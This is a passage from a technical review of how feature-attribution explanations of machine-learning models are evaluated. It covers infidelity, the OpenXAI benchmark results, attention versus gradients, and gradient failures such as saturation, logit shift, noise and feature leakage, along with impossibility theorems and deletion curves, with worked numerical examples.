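Infidelity doesn't use the gradient as a reference, but the gradient turns out to be the best possible attribution in one special case. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define the infidelity of an attribution φ as

INFD(φ) = E_I [ (I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

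To compute infidelity, the evaluator chooses a distribution and draws from it I, a list of amounts to subtract from the features. The attribution φ predicts that the model's score will fall by I · φ, and the actual fall is f(x) − f(x − I). Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two.

Suppose that I lowers only feature i, by a small amount ε. The error is zero when

φᵢ = (f(x) − f(x with xᵢ lowered by ε)) / ε

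As ε approaches zero, the right-hand side approaches the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, so the best attribution approaches the gradient. If ε equals xᵢ, the change sets the feature to zero, and the best φᵢ is the resulting fall in the score divided by xᵢ, which is the occlusion result per unit of the feature.

The function f(x) = x² at x = 3 has a gradient of 6 and shows how quickly the two answers separate.

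| Amount subtracted from x | Actual fall in f | Fall predicted by the gradient | Squared error | Best value of φ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.6 | 0.0001 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 (removal to zero) | 9 | 18 | 81 | 3 |

For a change of size h, the best value is 6 − h and the gradient's squared error is h⁴. The gradient is nearly perfect for small changes, but it predicts twice the actual fall when the feature is removed.

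Adding some tiny changes to a removal test barely alters what it measures. The formula squares an error that grows with the size of the change, so large changes dominate the average. For example, if changes of 0.1 and 3 are equally likely, the best single value of φ is 3.003, almost the same as for removal alone.

When there are several features, Yeh and his co-authors find the best attribution by a calculation like least-squares regression. It takes the average gradient along the path of each change, as integrated gradients does, then averages over the changes, giving more weight to larger ones. If each change sets a random group of features to zero, and the groups are weighted in a particular way, the best attribution multiplied by the input is the Shapley value that SHAP estimates.

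Testing very few input changes may leave the attribution almost unconstrained. If the only test is to set all three features in the three-feature model to zero, z falls by 1.4, and any φ that predicts this total has an infidelity of zero. For example, φ = (14, 0, 0) attributes everything to a and still predicts the total, since 14 × 0.1 = 1.4. An infidelity of zero on this test shows only that the attribution satisfies completeness.

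Infidelity also multiplies each number in the attribution by the change in the corresponding feature, so each number must be a rate. Gradient times input gives amounts, so the evaluator has to divide them by the feature values first. Without this step, gradient times input had a mean squared error of 0.05 on small changes in the three-feature model in the previous section. After the division, it equals the gradient, (4, 1, −2), and its error is zero.

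*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) developed a more general account, local function approximation, which treats LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods as different ways of fitting a simple model, such as a linear one, to the original model around one input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they cover and in how they penalise errors. The gradient corresponds to an extremely small neighbourhood, while SHAP's extends to the baseline.

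They prove that no single method can be the best in every neighbourhood. For the function x², the best value is 5.9 for a change of 0.1 but 3 for removal, so no single value is best for both. Scoring every method against the gradient tests all of them in the smallest neighbourhood. That is reasonable if the user wants to know about small changes, but as Shanklin and colleagues note, work that unifies explanation methods does not establish which test of faithfulness is justified for a given use.

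### The OpenXAI benchmark

The benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues contains eight datasets and two trained models for each, a logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers. Seven datasets contain real data on credit, income, criminal justice or health, and one is synthetic. The researchers tested six explanation methods and a random baseline on the first 1,000 test cases of each dataset. They used 11 metrics: the six scores from Krishna and colleagues, two prediction-gap scores that measure how much the output changes when features are perturbed, and three measures of stability.

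The six agreement scores need a ground-truth explanation. The rule that generated the data's labels could serve as one, but Agarwal and his co-authors explain that a model may not follow that rule. Suppose the labels depend only on features A and B, which are closely correlated with C and D. A model could learn to use C and D instead and still be accurate. An explanation that correctly named C and D would then score lower because it did not match the rule.

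They designed their synthetic dataset to avoid this problem, with well-separated clusters of points, independent features and a different set of relevant features in each cluster. They argue that the most accurate model for such data must follow the true rule in every cluster. This argument doesn't apply to their logistic regression, which reached 82% accuracy, compared with 90% for the neural network. A logistic regression has only one set of coefficients, so it cannot follow a different rule in each cluster.

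For the logistic-regression models, the ground truth is simply the model's own coefficients, as Agarwal and his co-authors specify in their appendix. The neural networks have no such reference, so the researchers report only prediction-gap and stability scores for them.

HELOC is one of the credit datasets. It has 23 features from 9,871 homeowners' applications for a home equity line of credit, and the model predicts whether the applicant will repay within two years. The results for logistic regression are:

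| Method | Rank correlation | Pairwise rank agreement | Feature agreement | Rank agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.946 | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.682 |
| SHAP | 0.291 | 0.603 | 0.195 | 0.029 |
| Gradient times input | 0.291 | 0.599 | 0.205 | 0.029 |
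| Random | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.149 | 0.046 |

SHAP and gradient times input score barely higher than random numbers on feature agreement and lower on rank agreement. Agarwal and his co-authors call these findings illustrative, but say the findings show how the benchmark can help identify the limitations of existing methods.

The published top-k scores probably cover only the top quarter of the features, although the researchers describe them as averages over every possible k. With 23 features, random rankings would average about 0.52 on feature agreement over every k, far above the random baseline's 0.149 in the table. Averaging over k from 1 to 6 would give 0.152.

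Sign agreement adds almost no information here. For gradient times input it is 0.205, the same as feature agreement, so every shared feature also had the right sign. This is because the researchers scaled the features from 0 to 1, and multiplying a gradient by a positive number doesn't change its sign.

### Full marks by construction

The perfect scores for the gradient methods follow from the choice of reference. A logistic regression with coefficients w and intercept b₀ outputs the probability p = sigmoid(w · x + b₀), and its gradient is

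∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) wᵢ

The factor p(1 − p) is positive and the same for every feature. In the three-feature model, p is 0.80 and the factor is 0.16, so the gradient of the probability is (0.63, 0.16, −0.32). This has the same order, signs and direction as the coefficients (4, 1, −2). The gradient therefore scores 1 on cosine similarity and on all six metrics from Krishna and colleagues, whatever the data. SmoothGrad averages several such gradients and gets the same scores.

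Integrated gradients belongs to this group only because Agarwal and his co-authors, according to their list of settings, switched off the method's usual multiplication of the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. Without that step, the method returns an average of gradients, which for logistic regression is again a positive multiple of the coefficients. With the multiplication switched on and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients would rank the features exactly as gradient times input does. Its rank correlation would then be 0.291 instead of 1.000, which would move it from joint first place to joint last among the real methods.

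The gradient methods would have ranked in the opposite order if the ground truth had been each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. Because rank correlation is symmetric, gradient times input would then have scored 1.000 and the plain gradient 0.291. Both references correctly describe the same logistic regression. As in the experiment by Potyka and colleagues, the low scores for SHAP and gradient times input therefore don't show that either method made an error.

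The benchmark's prediction-gap test also favors attributions that measure sensitivity, because it perturbs features with small amounts of random noise. Its scores are therefore not independent support for the gradient. When the researchers perturbed the top-ranked features for HELOC, the average change in probability was 0.076 for both the gradient and LIME, 0.046 for gradient times input and 0.045 for SHAP.

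There is still a good case for using the coefficients because, unlike a rule behind the data or an annotator's opinion, they are a known fact about the model. A method that claims to measure sensitivity but can't recover the coefficients of a logistic regression is flawed, and a developer should find this out before trying the method on a neural network. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju similarly recommend that a method should recover the original model whenever that model is simple enough for the method to represent exactly.

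This defence justifies using the test to catch faults, but not to rank the methods that pass. A result is informative only if the method could have failed. LIME could have failed because it has no access to the coefficients or gradients and has to estimate the model's behaviour from its outputs on altered inputs, so its rank correlation of 0.946 is the most informative result in the table. For the plain gradient, a score below 1 would only mean a bug or a mismatch in the chosen output, as the signs on the leaderboard suggest.

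The circularity is worse for neural networks. If an evaluator uses a network's gradient as the reference, the gradient method will again score perfectly by construction. But a network has no fixed coefficients that the evaluator could use to confirm that the gradient describes the model well beyond a tiny neighbourhood of the input.

### Gradients as a check on attention

Comparing an explanation with the gradient is less circular when the explanation comes from a different part of the model, such as the attention weights that many language models compute. These weights are positive numbers that add up to 1 and determine how much each word's internal representation contributes to the next step. Researchers often display them as a heatmap over the text, assuming that a word with a large weight mattered to the output.

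Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention Is Not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. The weights generally correlated only weakly with gradients, and very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction. Jain and Wallace concluded that attention weights do not in general explain a model's output.

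Attention weights and input gradients can rank words differently. Suppose a model's score is the sum of each word's internal value multiplied by its attention weight. One word has a weight of 0.7, and its internal value rises by 0.1 for each unit of change in the input. Another has a weight of 0.2 and an internal value that rises by 1. With the weights held fixed, their gradients are 0.07 and 0.2, so the score is more sensitive to the second word even though the first gets more attention. In a recurrent network, a word's internal representation also carries information about the words around it, so a large weight may not reflect the importance of that word alone.

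The weak correlations are good evidence against reading attention weights as sensitivities. They are weaker evidence against other readings, such as the claim that the weights describe how the network combines its internal representations, because a comparison with input gradients doesn't test that claim.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention Is Not Not Explanation* that whether attention is an explanation depends on the definition of explanation. They directed most of their criticism at the experiment with alternative attention weights. According to Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, Wiegreffe and Pinter also cautioned against treating gradients as ideal or as the ground truth, but still used them as a proxy for the inputs' meaning within the model.

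Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh argue that no single explanation method can be a universal standard, because different attribution methods often give inconsistent results. This matters more for attention than for the logistic regressions in OpenXAI, where the coefficients can confirm the gradient's ranking. When attention weights and gradients disagree in a recurrent network, the correlation between them alone doesn't show which misrepresents the model.

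## When input gradients misrepresent the model

An input gradient is exact for very small changes to the input, but it is a poor reference for scoring explanations that are meant, or read, as describing something else. An evaluator can check for most of the known weaknesses, but each remedy has a drawback, and several change what the evaluation measures.

### Saturation

Sundararajan and his co-authors illustrate saturation with a model that has one feature:

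f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, yet setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. An explanation that gave x no importance would match the gradient but violate one of the widely accepted axioms that Wang and colleagues list, which requires a non-zero attribution for any feature whose change alters the prediction.

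Classifiers often saturate because their last step squeezes the score between 0 and 1. For a sigmoid output, the factor p(1 − p) in the gradient falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.001 at p = 0.999, but this doesn't change the ranking of the features. Saturation inside the network is worse because it can flatten the output for some features and not for others.

The clearest sign that gradients misrepresent a model is a feature whose gradient is near zero but whose removal changes the output a lot. A check that takes less computation is to multiply each gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline, add up the products, and compare the sum with the actual difference in output between the input and the baseline. Here the sum is 0 and the difference from a baseline of 0 is 1. A large gap means the output doesn't change linearly between the two points. A small gap is less informative,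 because errors in different features can cancel.

Integrated gradients is the usual remedy. Along the path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1. The answer depends on the baseline, however:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Average gradient on the path to x = 2 | Integrated gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
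| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

According to Sarpong and Commey, common baselines include all zeros, the population mean, a sample from the training data and, for images, a blurred copy. An evaluator can average over many baselines to avoid relying on one, but the result still depends on which ones they choose. Each path also takes many gradient calculations instead of one.

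Integrated gradients also no longer measures the effect of a small change in the input. The gradient correctly shows that a small increase would not help someone at x = 2, but the attribution of 1 could easily suggest that it would.

### Logit shift

A classifier usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits f₁, f₂ and so on into probabilities with the softmax function:

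pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that the added amount can depend on the input, in which case it changes the gradient of every logit without changing any prediction.

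Suppose a model with two features, u and v, has the logits 2u for "approve" and u for "refuse". A second model adds 5v to both. At u = 1 the two models compare as follows:

| | First model | Second model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logits | 2u and u | 2u + 5v and u + 5v |
| Probability of "approve" | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Gradient of the "approve" logit for (u, v) | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
| Gradient of the difference between the logits | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
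| Gradient of the log-probability of "approve" | (0.27, 0) | (0.27, 0) |

Feature v has no influence on the second model's predictions, but it has the largest logit gradient. Integrated gradients doesn't help, because it would give v an attribution of 5 times its distance from the baseline.

The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't prevent the logits from containing a term shared by all classes. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore asked why logit gradients look sensible at all. They suggest that a classifier's logits also implicitly model what images in each class look like. On this view, the logit gradient shows which pixel changes would make an image more typical of its class, so it reflects the data as much as the decision.

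They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, by training networks with penalties that made this implicit model fit the data better or worse. They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least important with the image's mean value and measured accuracy. Gradients from the networks with the better fit were better at finding unimportant pixels, even in the original network, where they did better than that network's own gradients.

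This result should worry anyone who treats a network's logit gradient as the ground truth about that network, but it is weaker evidence for the proposed cause. One of the successful penalties only kept the gradients small, and a network trained this way may do better because its gradients are less noisy.

A feature that has the same large gradient in every class's logit is a sign of a shared term. Evaluators can remove it by using the log-probability, whose gradient is a weighted average of differences between logits:

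∇ log pᵢ = Σⱼ pⱼ (∇fᵢ − ∇fⱼ)

Anything common to all the logits cancels in the gradient of the softmax probability, but this gradient almost vanishes when the model is confident. At u = 8 in the example, the probability is 0.9997 and its gradient with respect to u is only 0.0003, small enough for noise to obscure. The gradient of the difference between two logits stays at 1, but with more than two classes someone has to choose which class to compare against.

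Researchers disagree about whether to use gradients of logits or probabilities. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend avoiding logit gradients altogether. *An interpretable TimeMIL framework for fNIRS*, which applies attributions to a model that distinguishes schizophrenia from bipolar disorder using brain measurements, explains the logit to reduce the mixing of gradients between classes that softmax causes. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that gradient methods' results vary significantly between logits and probabilities, and that both plain and integrated gradients were better at localisation with logits. Evaluators should therefore at least report which output they differentiated, and score both if they can.

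A developer can alter a model's gradients without changing its predictions, so an auditor shouldn't assume an explanation is faithful just because it matches the gradients.

### Noise

A gradient can also be accurate at one point and useless a tiny distance away. Take a score with a very fine ripple in it:

score = x + 0.01 × sin(1000x)

The score never differs from x by more than 0.01, so for most purposes the slope is 1. But the gradient is 1 + 10 × cos(1000x), which swings between −9 and 11. Changing x by about 0.003 can take it from one extreme to the other.

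Many deep networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it. As the input changes, many of these units switch on and off. The network's output changes without jumps, but its gradient jumps at every switch. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) studied networks with random weights and found that the gradients of a network with one hidden layer resemble a random walk, so nearby inputs have similar gradients. In deeper networks, the gradients resemble white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. The correlation between gradients at nearby inputs falls as 1/2ᴸ in a feedforward network with L layers, reaching about a thousandth at ten layers.

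That result describes networks before training, and the random starting weights probably explain little of the noise in trained networks. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, found on four image datasets that the gradients after training were uncorrelated with those before training and at least ten times larger. Another proposed cause, which Wang and colleagues describe, is that irrelevant features activate some units and so receive non-zero gradients. RectGrad, which builds on this idea, passes a gradient back through a unit only if it exceeds a threshold. It produces cleaner heatmaps, but someone has to set the threshold, and the result is no longer the derivative of the model's output.

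To check whether a gradient is noisy, an evaluator can add a disturbance to the input that is too small to affect the prediction, recompute the gradient, and correlate the two gradients' feature rankings. If the correlation is low, a score that compares an explanation with either gradient is weak evidence about whether the explanation is faithful.

SmoothGrad reduces this noise by averaging. Because the average of the slopes is the slope of the average, it estimates the exact gradient of a different function, the model's output blurred over the noise:

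average of ∇f(x + ε) = ∇(average of f(x + ε))

For the rippled score, SmoothGrad gives almost exactly 1 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.005. For the saturated model at x = 2, it gives 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.5 and 0.16 with a standard deviation of 1. The result is higher with more noise because more of the noisy copies fall below x = 1, where the output still has a slope.

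The amount of noise therefore helps define which sensitivity is being measured. Suppose a model outputs max(0, x − 1) and the input is 0.9. Very small changes to x don't affect the output, so an explanation that gives x zero sensitivity is correct. SmoothGrad with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a sensitivity of about 0.31, so an evaluator who uses it as the reference would mark this explanation down. SmoothGrad also takes its gradients at noisy inputs, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

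### Feature leakage

Many people read a heatmap of gradients as showing the parts of an image that mattered to the prediction. Shah and colleagues state this assumption precisely, as the claim that features with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction than features with smaller ones. They test it with a score called DiffROAR, which adapts remove-and-retrain (ROAR), covered in the next section.

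The test starts with a trained network and ranks the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients. One copy of the dataset keeps only the top k percent of pixels in each image and sets the rest to zero. Another keeps only the bottom k percent. The researchers train new networks of the same design on each copy and compare their accuracy:

DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with the top k percent − accuracy with the bottom k percent

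A good ranking gives a positive score, and a random one gives zero on average. Shah and colleagues compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered slightly to cause mistakes.

| Network and dataset | Standard training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small network, house numbers (SVHN) | Positive | Positive, 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
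| Small network, clothing (Fashion MNIST) | About the same as random | Positive |
| ResNet-50, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Negative below k = 40% | Positive |
| ResNet-18, larger photographs (ImageNet-10) | Negative below k = 40% | Positive |

In the two larger networks with standard training, the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classifying the images than those with the largest. Three other designs gave similar results on CIFAR-10. At k = 20%, their scores were about −5, 2 and 1 points after standard training and about 15 after adversarial training. Using the gradient of the loss instead of the logit didn't change the pattern, so logit shift can't explain it.

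DiffROAR measures how useful the pixels are to a new network, so it assumes, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, that the new network learns the same features as the old one. It also can't evaluate rankings on data in which every feature carries the same information, because then no ranking is better than another.

The BlockMNIST dataset allows a more conclusive test because the relevant region is known. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that carries no information. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. The gradients of standard networks still highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

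Shah and colleagues' explanation, which they call feature leakage, is that the gradient highlights where the relevant feature appears in other images as well as where it appears in this one. They tested this with a version of the dataset in which the digit was always at the top, and the gradients of standard networks then highlighted only the top block.

In a simplified version, each input has ten numbers, all zero except for a single +1 or −1 somewhere in the first five, and the class is the sign of that number. A model can classify every input correctly by adding up the first five numbers. Its gradient is then 1 for each of the five and 0 for the rest, so it doesn't show which of the five determined the class. No linear model's gradient can show this, but a neural network's could. However, Shah and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer has an optimal solution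 whose gradients are equally large on all five, and networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way in practice.

The same toy data suggest why adversarial training helps. Lowering every number by 0.35 in an input with +1 in the third position changes the sum of the first five to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75, so the model gets the class wrong. A model that ignores any number between −0.5 and 0.5 would use only the 0.65 left in the third position and get the class right. Its gradient at the original input is zero everywhere except the third position. Training against such changes therefore favours a model whose gradients don't leak. It is unclear how far this applies to large networks, and Shah and colleagues leave the question to future work.

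It is debatable whether leakage is a fault of the gradient. A digit drawn in the empty block could well change the prediction, and a gradient there correctly reflects this. Shah and colleagues accept that the behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but argue that it misleads people who want to know which parts of a particular image mattered. Both points are right, because how the prediction would respond to a change in the image is a separate question from which parts of the existing image mattered.

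Switching to another attribution method doesn't solve the problem. SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion and two methods that modify the backward pass also highlighted the uninformative block. Occlusion uses no gradients, so its result suggests that covering the pattern in that block affects the network's score, even though the predicted class stays the same.

An evaluator can look for leakage by blanking a highlighted region and checking whether the prediction changes. Adversarial training is the only remedy in these experiments, and it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. It also produces a different model, so it does not help an auditor who has to explain the model already in use.

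Leakage is easy to confuse with giving importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes gradients, integrated gradients, SHAP and LIME for doing this. For example, if one sensor records a signal plus background noise and another records only the noise, a good model subtracts the second from the first. The second sensor's reading alone gives no information about the signal, but the model uses it, so a non-zero attribution is faithful to the model. It would be an error only if the explanation were presented as a description of the data.

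### The impossibility theorem for complete and linear attributions

Integrated gradients and SHAP are popular partly because they avoid saturation and satisfy appealing axioms. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that two of those axioms make the methods unreliable for inferring what the model would do if a feature changed, which is a very common use of them.

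The first axiom, completeness, requires the attributions to sum to the change in output from the baseline. The second, linearity, applies to models that are a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. It requires each feature's attribution to be the same as if that feature's function were the whole model.

The theorem also requires a model class rich enough to contain simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent. The baseline must reach outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as a black image normally does.

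Three models with one feature show how the proof works. The baseline is 0 and the input is 1.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| min(3x, 2 − x) | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1 |
| max(−3x, x − 2) | 0 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

With one feature, completeness alone requires the attribution to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. The first two models have the same attribution, but increasing x raises the output of one and lowers the output of the other. The first and third models respond identically to a small increase in x, but their attributions have opposite signs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, a rich class of models contains one with both, so the attribution value doesn't guarantee anything about the local behaviour.

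They express the conclusion in terms of a test. A user looks at the attribution and decides whether the model is, say, increasing or decreasing in a feature. Let sensitivity be the chance that the user correctly says "decreasing" in the worst case among decreasing models, and specificity the equivalent for "increasing". For any complete and linear method and any decision rule,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

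A person who ignored the attribution and said "decreasing" 70% of the time would already reach this limit, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. The same limit applies to deciding whether a feature matters at all in the neighbourhood, so an attribution of zero for a watermark on an X-ray doesn't show that the model ignores it.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions may be more reliable on trained models than on the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues address this in two ways. First, they consider models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, the sign of a complete and linear attribution differs from the sign of the slope 25% to 50% of the time. These models are too simple for the main theorem to apply, so the failure doesn't require a contrived function.

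Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets. For each feature, they moved its value up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded whether the output rose or fell, and whether it changed much. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these results about as well as random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to random. The image experiments may be less informative, because each feature was a single pixel, which rarely has much effect.

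Some methods still work despite the theorem. Plain gradients give perfect answers to questions about sufficiently small changes, although Bilodeau and colleagues prove that complete and linear methods can fail even there. Most attribution methods also work for linear models. Users can always change the feature and run the model again, which is how the researchers obtained their correct answers. But with 20 altered copies per feature, a model with 23 features needs 460 runs for one applicant, and the user learns the answer only to the question they thought to ask.

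The theorem doesn't show that completeness is false or useless. A lender can still use integrated gradients to divide the gap in model output between a refused applicant and a reference applicant among the features, but the result doesn't tell the applicant which direction to change each feature. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata at once. This is inaccurate, because complete and linear methods exist and the problem is what people infer from them.

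Correlated features cause a separate problem. Suppose two features are identical throughout the training data, and two equally accurate models each use a different one. A faithful ranking puts a different feature first for each model, so it isn't stable. A single ranking for both models is unfaithful to one of them, and calling the features tied leaves the pair unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the attributions add up. An evaluator explaining only one model can avoid the conflict by giving up stability across models.

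*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another negative result, this time for very simple functions of a single group of correlated features, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues assume richer models. It also proves that attributions to groups of features can succeed where attributions to individual features fail, although the user then learns less about each feature within a group.

### Words have no small changes

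A word can't change by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. A language model's gradient describes how the output changes when a word's embedding moves slightly, but the moved embedding almost never matches another word's. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 embeddings for words and pieces of words, scattered through a space with at least 768 dimensions.

Gradient length can mislead even if the model is linear. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, and the words that could fill positions A and B in a sentence differ only in the first. The gradient is (1, 3) at A and (2, 0) at B. Their lengths are 3.2 and 2, so A appears more important. But substituting a word whose first coordinate is lower by 1 reduces the score by 1 at A and by 2 at B. The gradient at A is longer only because of its second coordinate, which no substitution changes.

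Curvature adds to the problem, because word embeddings are far apart and the gradient at one may not hold at another. Gradient times input and integrated gradients don't avoid this, since both rely on moving the embedding towards a baseline, often zero, and the points in between usually don't correspond to any text a person could write.

An evaluator can check by swapping in real words. If e is the embedding of the original word, e′ that of the substitute and g the gradient, the gradient predicts a change in score of

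g · (e′ − e)

and one run of the model gives the actual change. If the predictions are poor, the actual changes are a better reference. They require a run for every substitute, and someone must choose the substitutes. Replacing "dull" with "brilliant" in a film review asks a different question from replacing it with "long", and some swaps leave a sentence that no one would write. In some experiments, which the next section covers, rationales based on a language model's gradients do worse than random ones.

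### Attributions to a language model's internal features

The activations inside a language model are continuous numbers, so they can change by small amounts. Researchers can also change them directly and observe the result. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's activations as many features, most of which are inactive at any time. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person could name.

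The experiment scored importance and direction separately. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) had already argued for this distinction. An explanation can correctly identify a word as having a large effect but get the sign wrong, presenting evidence against the prediction as evidence for it. Liu and colleagues replaced the feature with the largest weight in each explanation and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction implied by the feature's sign. Most of the nine methods they tested, which included gradient times input and integrated gradients, often failed this check.

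Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the autoencoder's features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input (measured from an average baseline) to explain the probe. To find each feature's actual effect, they increased its activation at the last word and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The rank correlations between attributions and effects over 116 features were low:

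| Probe | Attribution | Importance | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input (identical) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Small neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Small neural network | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

After correction for multiple tests, the only statistically significant correlations in the table were the importance correlations of 0.256, 0.278 and 0.279 and the direction correlation of 0.410.

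These numbers are weaker evidence against attribution than they look. The attributions explain the probe, while the effects are changes in GPT-2's output, and the probe and GPT-2 may use the features differently. A bigger problem is that Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the attributions over 2,000 test sentences before comparing them with the effects. For the linear probe, a feature's attribution is its weight multiplied by the gap between its activation and its average activation in 100 background sentences. Both sets of sentences are random draws from the same dataset, so the average gap should be close to zero and its sign mostly due to chance. The direction correlation should therefore be near zero even if the attribution for each sentence were accurate.

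Their results for individual sentences fit this reading. They switched off features one at a time in 100 sentences, considering only active features. With the linear probe, the direction correlation was 0.144 for sentence-specific attributions and −0.311 for averaged ones. With the neural probe, the corresponding values were 0.094 and −0.438. The sentence-specific attributions therefore did better, though their correlations were still weak.

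A linear probe's weights are its gradient, and they did best on direction in the main test. That test increased a feature's activation, which measures sensitivity, so the gradient had an advantage over methods that measure contribution. The gradient did badly on importance, possibly because the researchers scaled each increase to the feature's usual activation, which the weights don't take into account.

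Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a phrase with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a feature that had changed above a random other feature 79% of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, it did so 52% of the time, barely above chance, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the pairs. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Finding nothing in an attribution after a deletion is therefore poor evidence that nothing changed.

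With the neural probe, the three attribution methods agreed with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80) much better than they agreed with the measured effects. Researchers sometimes find such agreement reassuring. *An interpretable TimeMIL framework for fNIRS*, for instance, treats consistent results from integrated gradients and a related version of SHAP as grounds for more confidence in the brain signals they identify. But both methods rely on gradients and baselines, so they can agree because both are wrong in the same way.

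## Scoring an explanation by changing the input

An evaluator can also test an explanation without gradients, by changing input features and running the model again. If the explanation is faithful, changing the features it ranks highest should move the output more than changing the ones it ranks lowest. Such tests need only the model's outputs, and the changes can be as large as needed to test the explanation's claim. However, the evaluator has to choose a perturbation operator, which is the rule for changing a feature, such as deleting it, adding noise to it, blurring it or replacing it. This choice matters because two operators can lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanation.

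### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve shows the model's score as the evaluator removes features one at a time, starting with the feature that the explanation ranks highest. If s(xₖ) is the score after k removals and the input has n features, the area under the curve is

deletion area = (1/n) Σₖ₌₁ⁿ (s(xₖ₋₁) + s(xₖ)) / 2

A lower area under the deletion curve is better, because removing important features should make the score fall early. An insertion curve starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a higher area is better.

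The three-feature model from earlier sections is small enough to work through by hand. It computes z = 4a + b − 2c and outputs sigmoid(z), with a = 0.1, b = 2 and c = 0.5. Gradient times input is (0.4, 2, −1), which gives the removal order b, a, c. With zero as the baseline, the deletion curve is:

| Features removed | z | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| b | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| b and a | −1 | 0.27 |
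| b, a and c | 0 | 0.50 |

The first and last outputs count half, so the area is (0.40 + 0.35 + 0.27 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.42. The gradient, (4, 1, −2), gives the order a, b, c and an area of 0.55. The average over all six possible orders is 0.63, so both attributions beat a random ranking, and gradient times input does better. Gradient times input also does better on insertion, with an area of 0.82 compared with 0.72 for the gradient.

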